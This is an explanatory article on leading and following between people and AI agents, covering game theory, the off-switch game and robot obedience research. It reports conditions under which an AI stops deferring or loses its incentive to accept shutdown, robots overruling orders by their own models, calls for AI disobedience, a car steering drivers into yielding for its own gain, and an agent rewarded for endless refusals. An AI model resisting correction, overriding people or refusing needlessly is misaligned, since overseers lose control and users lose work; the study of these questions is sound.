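# Leading and following in coordination and negotiation between people and AI

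## What it means for a person or a machine to lead

When a person and an AI agent work on one task, each has to decide whether to go along with the other's plan or keep its own. The leader is the partner who settles on a plan first and expects the other to adapt to it. The follower waits for that plan, or watches it develop, and responds. The agent may be a robot, a video game character or a language model, and the partners may share a goal completely or only in part. Much of the theory comes from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934 what happens when one firm sets its output before its rival does.

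In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) give the example of a person and a robot who have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door (plan A) or has its back to the door (plan B). If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move. Plan A works better for the pair because it gives the robot's forward-facing sensor a clear view of the door, but a person who is new to the robot doesn't know this and may well prefer plan B.

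Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 6 and disagreement is worth nothing. Each cell below gives the person's payoff, then the robot's.

| | Robot turns towards A | Robot turns towards B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Person turns towards A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Person turns towards B** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 |

This is a common-payoff game, in which both players always receive the same reward. They have nothing to bargain over, but they can still end up with 0. The table doesn't move if the person and the robot each insist on their own plan and push in opposite directions, or if each waits for the other to start. They can also both switch to the other's plan at the same moment and so still disagree, like two pedestrians who keep sidestepping into each other. This happened in 23% of the samples in a pilot study by Nikolaidis and colleagues.

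A player's best response is the action that gives it the best result, given what the other player does. If the robot is sure that the person will turn towards B, its best response is B, which is then worth 6 while A is worth 0, even though A would be worth 10 if the person chose it too. If the robot is unsure and thinks the person will choose A with probability *p*, then A is worth 10*p* on average and B is worth 6(1 − *p*), so A is better when *p* is above 3/8. The robot should therefore choose A even if it thinks the person is somewhat more likely to choose B, but not if it thinks B is very likely.

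A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. In the table, both partners choosing A is one, and so is both choosing B. Each is also a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if both partners use it. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces a stricter philosophical sense of the word to David Lewis's 1969 book. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right. Everyone follows it because they expect everyone else to, and at least one alternative would have worked if people had settled on it instead. A convention sustains itself whether or not it is the best one available. A pair used to choosing B will stay with B, because whoever tries A alone gets nothing.

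### When the partners prefer different plans

In a mixed-motive game, both players gain from agreement but prefer different agreements. Suppose the human's favourite plan gives the human a payoff of 3 and the agent 2, the agent's favourite gives the human 2 and the agent 3, and a mismatch again gives both nothing.

| | Agent plays the human's favourite | Agent plays its own favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
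| **Human plays own favourite** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Human plays the agent's favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes. It has two equilibria in which the partners match, one for each plan, and a third in which both randomise. To find the third, let *q* be the probability that the agent plays its own favourite. The human then expects 3(1 − *q*) from holding out and 2*q* from giving in. The human is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which makes *q* = 3/5. The game is symmetric, so the human also holds out with probability 3/5.

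The pair settles on the human's favourite with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and on the agent's favourite with the same probability, so they match 48% of the time. Both hold out in 36% of cases, and both give in in the remaining 16%. Each has an expected payoff of 6/25 × 3 + 6/25 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 the follower gets.

This is the basic argument for having a leader, and it doesn't depend on the leader being wise or its plan being good. A shared coin toss would do as well on average and be fairer. If both partners follow the human's plan on heads and the agent's on tails, they never mismatch and each gets 2.5 on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this solution, which Robert Aumann named a correlated equilibrium, and gives the traffic light as an everyday example. The solution requires a signal that both partners can see and have already agreed to follow.

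### The leader-follower solution

Stackelberg's solution takes the order of moves as given. The leader goes through its possible actions, works out for each one how the follower would best respond, and picks the action that turns out best for itself once that response is counted in. As a formula:

$$a_L^{*} \in \arg\max_{a_L}\; u_L\big(a_L,\, \mathrm{BR}_F(a_L)\big), \qquad \mathrm{BR}_F(a_L) = \arg\max_{a_F}\; u_F(a_L, a_F)$$

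Here *u* is a player's payoff, *a* is its action, BR is the best response, and L and F mark the leader and the follower. If the follower has two equally good responses, the usual version of the solution assumes it picks the one the leader prefers. In the game just described, a human leader chooses the human's favourite and the agent matches because 2 is more than 0, so the human gets 3 and the agent gets 2. If the agent leads, the human gets 2 and the agent gets 3. In the table game, it makes no difference who leads, provided the leader knows what the plans are worth, because either one picks A and both get 10.

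In theory, a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, as von Stengel and Zamir (2004) prove in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. Their result does not guarantee this for the follower. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game in which the leader earns 2 when the players move simultaneously and 3.5 when it commits to tossing a fair coin between its two actions. The same payoffs imply that the follower drops from 1 to 0.5. The finding that even the follower gains therefore applies to games where the main danger is a mismatch between the players' actions, but not to every game with a leader.

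The solution also assumes that the partners agree on who is leading. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) programmed the procedure into one-tenth-scale cars approaching a crossing. A hundred times a second, the controller went through the accelerations open to the leader, found the follower's best reply to each, and selected the pair that was best for the leader. When one car was set as leader and the other as follower, the leader went through and the follower gave way. Two leaders collided and two followers both yielded, the same failures as in the table, but here caused by how the roles were assigned.

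Choosing who leads and who follows is therefore itself a coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a phone call that drops, so that one person must call back. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, they don't talk. Whoever calls pays for the call, so each would prefer that the other did it, but would rather pay than not talk. A rule such as "the one who called first calls back" solves the problem, and any other rule for choosing the caller would work too if both people knew it.

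### Why the follower has to see the commitment

Commitment means holding to one plan whatever the partner does, and it influences the partner only if the partner knows about it. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Thomas Schelling with the two conditions: the commitment must be irreversible, and the leader must have a reliable way of communicating it. A robot that has fixed on plan A but gives no sign of it isn't leading, and its partner may still choose a different plan.

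Researchers disagree about how reliable the communication has to be. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in observing the first move eliminates the first mover's advantage. The game that Huck and Müller used to test this claim illustrates the reasoning. The leader and the follower each choose S or C, and the follower wants to match the leader. The leader gets 4.80 marks if both play S and 3.20 if both play C, so a leader whose choice is visible plays S. Suppose instead that the follower sees only a signal that is right 99% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader plays S will treat any contrary signal as an error and play S anyway. But the leader could then get 6.40 by playing C while the follower plays S, so the follower has no grounds for that certainty. Without randomising, the only stable outcome is that both play C,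 as if nobody had moved first.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If one allows them, there is an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. People in the laboratory behaved much more as they predicted. With the 99% signal, 13 of 20 leaders in Huck and Müller's experiment chose S in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 90% signal the number rose from 7 to 14, and a separate group that played ten rounds finished with 9 of 11. Followers mostly took the signal at face value: of 212 times that they saw S, they answered with C only 16 times.

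The worry is smaller for the coordination games above. Matching on the leader's favourite is already an equilibrium when both players move at once, so noise can't remove it. Noise does remove the guarantee of that outcome, because matching on the follower's favourite becomes stable as well. The effort needed to observe the leader may matter more than noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, both players end up with the payoffs they would have had if the action were hidden. An agent that buries its plan in a long log may create the same problem, because the follower must make an effort to find the plan.

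### Cheap talk

The partners could tell each other what they mean to do. Messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody are called cheap talk. The speaker can announce A and then do B. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that talk still affects payoffs whenever people act on it, and that a speaker with the same interests as the listener has no reason to mislead. In the table game, saying "I'm turning towards A" is enough to coordinate, because a listener who believes it does best to choose A, and the speaker then has every reason to do as announced.

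With payoffs of 3 and 2, the same sentence is weaker because both partners can announce their own favourites and neither announcement rules anything out. Farrell (1987) analysed payoffs of this kind in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* and found that talk brings partial coordination, but cannot make it complete if there is even slight conflict.

There is also always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which talk has no effect. The speaker sends noise, the listener ignores it, and neither would do better by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin think this absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. It is a more serious possibility for agents that learn their signals in training. Garrido-Merchán notes that a training run that ends with the channel unused has converged to an equilibrium of the game, so widening the channel won't fix the problem.

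### Moving first, having authority and knowing more

In ordinary speech, "taking the lead" can mean acting or settling on a plan first, having the authority to decide when the two parties disagree, or knowing which plan is better. One party may have all three, as a good manager sometimes does, but they can also be split. In the example of the person and the robot with the table, the robot has the information about its sensor, the person presumably has the final say over the furniture, and either could start turning first.

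The formal role of leader doesn't determine who physically goes first. In the trials by Kataria and colleagues, the leader car sometimes let the other through because the other was closer to the crossing and the predicted penalty for a collision was too high. It led in the sense that its controller took the other car's response into account when choosing an action.

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, one side has the knowledge and the other has the authority. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the company hiring her doesn't. She speaks first, and the company then decides whether to give her a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth, the company believes her, and her knowledge determines which job she gets, although she has no authority. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the company learns nothing from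 her claim to be able and has to guess.

Like Sally, the robot knows more than the person. If their interests really coincide, it could say that it sees the door better under A and let the person decide. An agent's superior knowledge is a reason to take its information into account. Whether it is also a reason for the agent to move first, or to refuse to change course, depends on whether the agent could convey the information more easily in another way and whether the person has grounds to believe it.

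There are three main positions on what the agent should do when it cannot simply persuade the person. The first is that it should follow, doing what the human orders or expects even when its own estimate favours something else, and accept 6 where 10 was possible. The second is that it should commit to the better plan and let the human respond, which brings 10 if the person follows and nothing if they don't. Nikolaidis and colleagues defend the third, that the agent should lead people who are willing to adapt and follow those who aren't, accepting some disagreement while it finds out which kind of partner it has.

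## The case for following the human

In the table example, the robot had the better information, so the pair scored 4 points fewer when it followed the person. But often the person has the more important information. Someone who asks for help knows what they want it for, while the agent has to infer this from what they say and do. The person usually also has the right to decide and has to live with the result. An agent that overrules a person relies on its own model of what that person wants, which may be wrong in ways the agent can't notice.

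An AI agent can defer to a person by letting them veto its proposals or by carrying out their orders. The best-known formal argument for deference is about the veto.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to the human. It wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know *U*. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

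Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once yields ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 on average. A human who never errs allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −8, so deferring to the human yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 on average. The robot gains 4 by deferring because the human's decision depends on something the robot doesn't know.

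Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. With a human who never errs, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is what the pair gains from the robot waiting rather than switching off (5 in the example), and the second is what it gains from the robot waiting rather than acting at once (4). Neither can be negative, and both are positive if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. So the robot should wait even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

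People do err, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting yields ½ × 10(1 − *p*) − ½ × 8*p* = 5 − 9*p*. This is more than 1 only while *p* is below 4/9. The limit gets much stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the human errs less often than |
| --- | --- | --- |
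| 50% | 1 | 44% |
| 75% | 5.5 | 21% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0.8% |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and it loses by waiting for anyone who ever makes a mistake.

A fixed error rate is crude, since people are less likely to get a choice wrong when a lot depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also study a noisily rational human, who lets the action through with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). The number β measures how erratic the human is. With β = 2, this person would allow the +10 action 99% of the time and the −8 action about 2% of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting becomes

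$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action through, π′ is its slope, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's choice responds strongly to what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the interruptions came at random. The paper's example where the second term is larger is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler's button presses carry almost no information, so the car shouldn't offer an off switch.

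In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot extremely unsure of what people want, as designers might do to guarantee deference, led it to wait more and achieve less. The human and robot together did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted, and the loss from exaggerating its uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

### How far the result carries

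The game has one round, asking is free, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to the assumptions of a single round, a rational human and free feedback can produce agents that no longer defer. In the example, with a perfect human and even odds, asking is worth up to 4 points. Once the robot is 90% sure, waiting yields 9 points and acting yields 8.2, so a 1-point penalty for asking is enough to stop it from asking.

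Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves point out that a robot with another way to learn what the human wants might disable its off switch, learn, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such an alternative as a third condition for deference, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human. The possibility of learning in other ways is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that uncertainty alone will keep an agent deferential, because learning is supposed to reduce uncertainty. Once an agent has learned all it can from watching a person, uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

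In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the off-switch game with machine learning models. The human first sends the robot a list of preferences between pairs of options, and the robot uses them to estimate the human's payoffs. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred to the human. Robots that tracked their own uncertainty, by any of three methods, deferred in some cases and differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that if sending messages carries any penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs. They advise people who want a working off switch not to penalise the agent for asking.

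Adding agents may also weaken the result. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask whether agents that would each defer to a human when alone still do so together. If two competing agents each expect the other to act without asking, both have a reason to stop waiting for approval, because the one that waits may lose out.

### What a robot gains by disobeying

Obeying an order demands more of a robot than accepting a veto, since the robot may have to do something that looks wrong to it rather than just hold still. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a supervised task. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses what to do. Both receive the same reward, which depends on features of the action and the weight the human gives each one. The human knows the weights, but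 the robot has to infer them from the orders. Formally this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which something relevant stays hidden. The paper mostly analyses a simpler version in which the rounds don't affect one another.

The human is again noisily rational, ordering each action with a probability proportional to e^(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's value to the human. If β is 2 and one of two options is worth 2 more than the other, the human orders the better one 73% of the time. If the difference is 10, this rises to 99%.

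Milli and colleagues define two quantities for round *n*, in which the human gives the order *o*ₙ and the robot does *a*ₙ:

$$\text{obedience: } \mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n) \qquad\qquad \text{autonomy advantage: } \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)]$$

Obedience is the probability that the robot does as it is told. Autonomy advantage is how much more reward the robot earns, on average, than it would have earned by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can never do better than the person giving the orders.

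The optimal robot keeps a probability distribution over the human's possible weights, updates it after every order, and picks the action that is best on average. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. If the human never errs, the only weights still possible after an order are those under which the ordered action is best, so that action is also best on average and the robot takes it. If the human sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns the true weights, and from then on it can tell when an order is a mistake and disobeys it.

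Suppose a person likes coffee better than tea by 2 points every day, but orders the wrong one 27% of the time. The robot starts with no idea which the person prefers. The first order is for coffee, which makes the odds 2.7 to 1 that the person prefers coffee, so the robot obeys. The next four orders are also for coffee, but the sixth is for tea. The odds still favour coffee by about 55 to 1, so the robot brings coffee. The robot obeys less as it learns because evidence from earlier orders accumulates until a single new order can't outweigh it. In the long run it obeys 73% of orders and ignores the 27% that are mistakes, for an autonomy advantage of about 0.54 points a round.

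A robot learns more slowly from a more erratic person because the evidence is noisier, but it also has more of the person's mistakes to correct. In the simulations, the autonomy advantage rose later with such people but ended higher.

### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

The person who orders tea on the sixth day may have a sore throat. If the robot's model doesn't account for sore throats, it will treat the order as a slip and bring coffee, with the same 55-to-1 confidence as before. The theorem that the optimal robot never does worse than an obedient one assumes that the robot's model is correct, and Milli and colleagues point out that models of human preferences almost certainly won't be correct.

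They tested this in simulations with ten actions and ten features that the human cared about. When they left some features out of the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the pair would have done better with a robot that simply followed orders. When they added features that the human did not care about, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. They conclude that designers who are unsure should make the model too complex rather than too simple.

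The difference comes from which orders the robot can explain. Suppose a delivery robot judges routes only by time and tolls, and has three to choose from: 10 minutes and $1, 20 minutes and $2, or 30 minutes and $3. The person orders the middle one because it passes a pharmacy. Whatever weights the robot gives time and tolls, one of the outer routes scores at least as well, so the robot can't explain the order and overrules it. A robot whose model includes more features, even irrelevant ones, has more ways to explain an odd order and so more reason to follow it.

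Whether the robot follows an order also depends on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood learner uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores any prior expectation. Milli and colleagues prove that, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, this learner follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The optimal robot starts with prior expectations and may overrule even the first order. Misjudging how erratic the person is doesn't change the maximum-likelihood learner's actions, because the error rescales all its estimated weights and leaves the same action best. The same error can change what the optimal robot does, because its estimate of β determines how much an order counts against its prior.

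This behaviour on first orders lets the robot detect missing features. For an initial period, it obeys every order and checks whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. If the model has the right features and inexplicable orders are rare, the robot should find that it would have followed nearly all of them. If the share is too low, the robot treats its model as incomplete and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts acting on its estimates. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood learner when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

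All of these people were simulated, and their preferences had the form the robot assumed, a weighted sum of features. The test also works only if the missing feature matters early. If the pharmacy doesn't matter during the first ten deliveries, the robot will pass its own test and then overrule the person on the eleventh. Milli and colleagues favour robots that decide intelligently when to obey in the long term. Until models of people are better, they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

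Mistakes in the model can also undermine the off switch. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward model remove the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. This is a bad way for a safeguard to fail, since people are most likely to need to stop a robot that is badly specified. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands on weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes something closer to this. It gives the agent separate objectives, weighted so that deferring to the human and keeping the switch usable always count for more than the task, rather than deriving deference from uncertainty.

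### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and more. The table-carrying robot doesn't fit that description because it can see the door. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has private information, always deferring can be a mistake even if the human is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, the assistant knows which version the code was written for, and all four combinations are equally likely.

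| | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the person decides without knowing the code type. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The pair averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome is mild, and asks only about modern code, which could crash the computer. They then average (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

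But the assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then refuse only the two bad combinations, and the pair would get (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. So private knowledge is a weak argument against deference when the agent can report what it knows. Partial reports are less reliable, and they found cases in which a little communication led the assistant to defer less.

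The person also has to understand what a question from the agent means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she will approve it if she treats the robot's request as routine. In the model the robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If the robot expects her to approve, it makes the grab without asking, and the stack falls.

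If the operator instead understands that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she stops the grab. Tong calculates that a pair with this shared understanding scores 96 points more on average than a pair in which the robot always goes ahead. The operator can also learn what a request means over repeated rounds. This is harder with an agent that asks about everything, because it asks about good shelves as well as bad ones.

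### What a subordinate owes

In the formal models, the human is a source of information. But in most working relationships, the person giving orders also has a claim to obedience that doesn't depend on being right every time. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) describes what makes a relationship between a superior and a subordinate work for both. Both have a stake in the outcome and suit their roles. The subordinate carries out reasonable and ethical instructions competently and without needless delay, and the superior earns trust through sound judgment, taking responsibility and making good use of what the subordinate can contribute. An actor who doubts a director's unconventional staging may still go along with it.

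An AI system easily meets some of these conditions, since it works fast, doesn't tire and stays polite. Earp and colleagues think it falls short mainly in judging orders and answering for the results. People expect soldiers to refuse an order to harm civilians, and hold them responsible if they obey. Developers can program a system to refuse harmful orders, but Earp and colleagues note that such limits are often easy to get around and typically bind users rather than the designers, who can change them. In addition, no one can hold the system morally accountable for what it does.

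That gap is a reason not to obey every order, but it is also a reason for the human to lead. Earp and colleagues consider the view that real authority requires moral responsibility. On that view, an AI that gives orders is like a small child bossing her older siblings around, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. Earp and colleagues leave the question open. In practice, they think most people may be reluctant to hand over important decisions completely, or may start deferring to systems that consistently show high competence. Even so, if an AI picks the plan and it goes wrong, a person will have to answer for it, and that person has a good claim to make the decision.

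A standing rule that the human leads also settles the roles in advance, so the pair avoids the collisions and standoffs that happen when both partners lead or both follow.

A person can lead without directing every movement. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review robotic arms and similar devices that patients control through muscle or brain signals. They want the person to set the goals, make the important choices and step in when something goes wrong, which keeps the person accountable and preserves their sense of control. Many of these devices blend the person's and the machine's commands as (1 − α) × human + α × machine, where α = 0 gives the person full control. Some raise α as the machine's estimate of what the person is reaching for becomes more certain. This makes the movement smoother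 when the estimate is right, but it also shifts control to the machine based on the machine's own model, with the risk that Milli and colleagues identified.

Training an agent to be subordinate in general makes its safety depend on whoever is giving the orders. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on different constitutions. A constitution is a written set of principles that a model uses to criticise and revise answers, which then serve as training data. One constitution described a subordinate agent and drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave". Models trained on it showed the fewest tendencies that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking power or resisting monitoring, but they were also the easiest for users to misuse, for instance to get help with weapons or misinformation.

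Under current guidance, agents defer to people at first and can gain some autonomy later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every step of a long task. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. It also recommends that developers relax the approval requirements as the agent's record shows it to be reliable. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) goes further, calling for AI teammates that depart from strict obedience when necessary, especially where they outperform human judgment.

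## The case for committing to a plan and letting the human follow

Suppose the person carrying the table wrongly believes that plan A is worth only 4 to the pair, while plan B is worth 6. They will still choose A if they think the robot is more than 60% likely to turn that way. So if the robot visibly and reliably turns towards A, the person will follow, and the pair will get the 10 that A is really worth. This works even if the person doesn't know about the robot's sensor or agree that A is better, as long as they believe the robot won't change course.

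Commitment thus lets an agent use what it knows without explaining it, which matters when time is short. Two other arguments for commitment apply even if the agent knows nothing its partner doesn't. A partner that keeps to one plan is easier to predict, and if each partner waits for the other to start, they make no progress.

### Going first at an intersection

Self-driving cars sometimes fail to move when another driver has yielded to them. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 50 people drove through a virtual four-way intersection and met three kinds of self-driving car. The self-driving car matched its speed to the person's so they arrived at about the same time.

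| Self-driving car | Trials | Car crossed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never yields | 195 | 185 (95%) |
| Imitates human drivers | 200 | 84 (42%) |
| Always yields | 199 | 48 (24%) |

The car that always yielded still crossed first in about a quarter of its trials, which suggests that people sometimes waited for it while it waited for them. This rarely happened with the car that never yielded, which was also easy to plan around. In one scenario, drivers braked when either of the other cars came close, but accelerated behind the never-yielding car because it would soon be out of the way. However, it also went first in 70 of the 74 trials in which the person had the right of way, so the fact that people give way to a committed car doesn't mean they are better off.

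An agent that always gives way also encourages people to take advantage of it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a game-theoretic analysis by Millard-Ball, in which other road users always do best to take the gap in front of a car that always gives way. It also cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around a self-driving car. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues had 30 people drive in a simulator while a self-driving car tried to merge into their lane 20 times in a row. When the car predictably gave way, people increasingly drove on and blocked it.

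### A car that persuades drivers to give way

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) describes a self-driving car that tries to get the other driver to take the follower's role. Two cars approach a crossing on different roads. Each has 11 possible trajectories for the next five seconds and scores them by the distance covered, minus penalties for collisions and for hard braking or acceleration.

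In Stackelberg's solution, the follower responds to what the leader does. Here, the follower doesn't know what the leader will do and prepares for the worst. Suppose going is worth 10 if the other car stops and −100 if it doesn't, while waiting is worth at least 2 either way. The worst case is −100 for going and 2 for waiting, so the follower waits, even if the other car will probably stop. The leader assumes that the other driver reasons like this, expects them to wait, and goes. As formulas:

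$$u_F^{*} \in \arg\max_{u_F}\;\min_{u_L}\; R_F(u_L, u_F), \qquad u_L^{*} \in \arg\max_{u_L}\;\min_{u_F \in U_F^{*}}\; R_L(u_L, u_F)$$

Here *u* is a trajectory, *R* is its total score, and *U*\*_F is the set of trajectories that a cautious follower might choose.

The car can't observe whether the human driver is leading or following, so it estimates this from the driver's movements. It predicts how a leader and a follower would each have moved, compares both predictions with what the driver did, and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule. If it starts at even odds and the driver's movement is four times as likely from a leader as from a follower, the probability that the driver is leading rises to 80%.

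The car also assumes that the driver is making the same inference about the car and prefers the opposite role. If the car seems to be leading, a driver who was also leading switches to following with some probability, which measures how easily that driver can be influenced. In planning, the car assumes that the driver will keep their current role for the first part of the five seconds, then reconsider based on how the car has moved. It averages each trajectory's score over the four combinations of the driver's earlier and later roles. It then picks the trajectory with the best average among those with at most a 2% chance of coming within 7.5 metres of the other car. The car may therefore choose a movement partly because it makes the car look like a leader.

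He and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each setting. When both cars used the basic game without persuasion, a human driver who started as leader always crossed first. With the persuasive planner, the results depended heavily on what the car believed about the driver:

| Driver starts as | Driver's real chance of switching | Chance the car assumes | Car crosses first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
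| Leader | 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Leader | 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| Leader | 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| Leader | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Follower | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Follower | 100% | 95% | 38.9% |

The sharp drop between 98% and 95% comes from the safety limit. If the car estimates a 5% chance that the driver will keep going, it won't take the risk. None of the runs ended in a collision, even when the car overestimated how willing the driver was to switch.

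The "human" driver was a program that followed the same kind of role-switching rule that the car used to predict it, so the results show that the method works on drivers who behave as the model predicts. The car's goal was also to get through the intersection sooner, which benefits the car rather than the pair.

### The guide dog's refusal

An agent can also commit to something narrower than a whole plan, such as never taking a step that would hurt its partner. A guide dog does this when its handler tells it to cross and a car is coming. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, turn this into a game in which the handler leads by proposing a step and the dog either obeys or refuses. If the dog obeys, the pair takes the step, and if it refuses, they stay where they are. The handler can recognise a step that reaches the goal, but can't tell a harmful step from any other.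 The dog can tell all three apart. Each cell gives the handler's payoff, then the dog's:

| Proposed step | Dog obeys | Dog refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the goal | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Harms the handler | −1, −1 | 0, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |

When one step remains, the dog does best to refuse harmful proposals and obey all others. If a step would reach the goal, the handler proposes it and the dog obeys. Otherwise the proposal makes no difference, because the dog refuses anything harmful and harmless steps earn nothing.

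Although the dog is nominally the follower, it decides whether each step happens. A Stackelberg leader benefits from moving first because its action is already settled when the follower responds, but the handler's proposal has no effect until the dog obeys. By then the dog knows both what the handler wants and whether it is safe. The dog can only block steps, though, so the handler still decides where they are going. The off-switch game has the same structure, except that the robot proposes and the human has the veto. In both games, the veto belongs to whoever can better tell whether an action would be bad.

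Over many steps, the pair can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, such as a traffic island where every way off leads into heavy traffic. The handler keeps proposing to cross and the dog keeps refusing, so they stay safe but never get home. The dog earns a point for each of these refusals, so it prefers the trap to the goal. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the handler can prevent this by persistently proposing steps towards the goal, because the dog loses a point each time it refuses a good step, and that optimal play therefore reaches any reachable goal.

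This is convincing when the goal is one step away. When the goal is further away, the handler can't tell useful steps from harmful ones. A dog could lose one point by refusing a useful step, then earn many more by refusing steps in a trap. A designer could avoid this by not rewarding the dog for each refusal. Hornig and Mirsky see it as an advantage that the dog needs no reward for reaching the goal, because a safety system can then work without knowing the goal.

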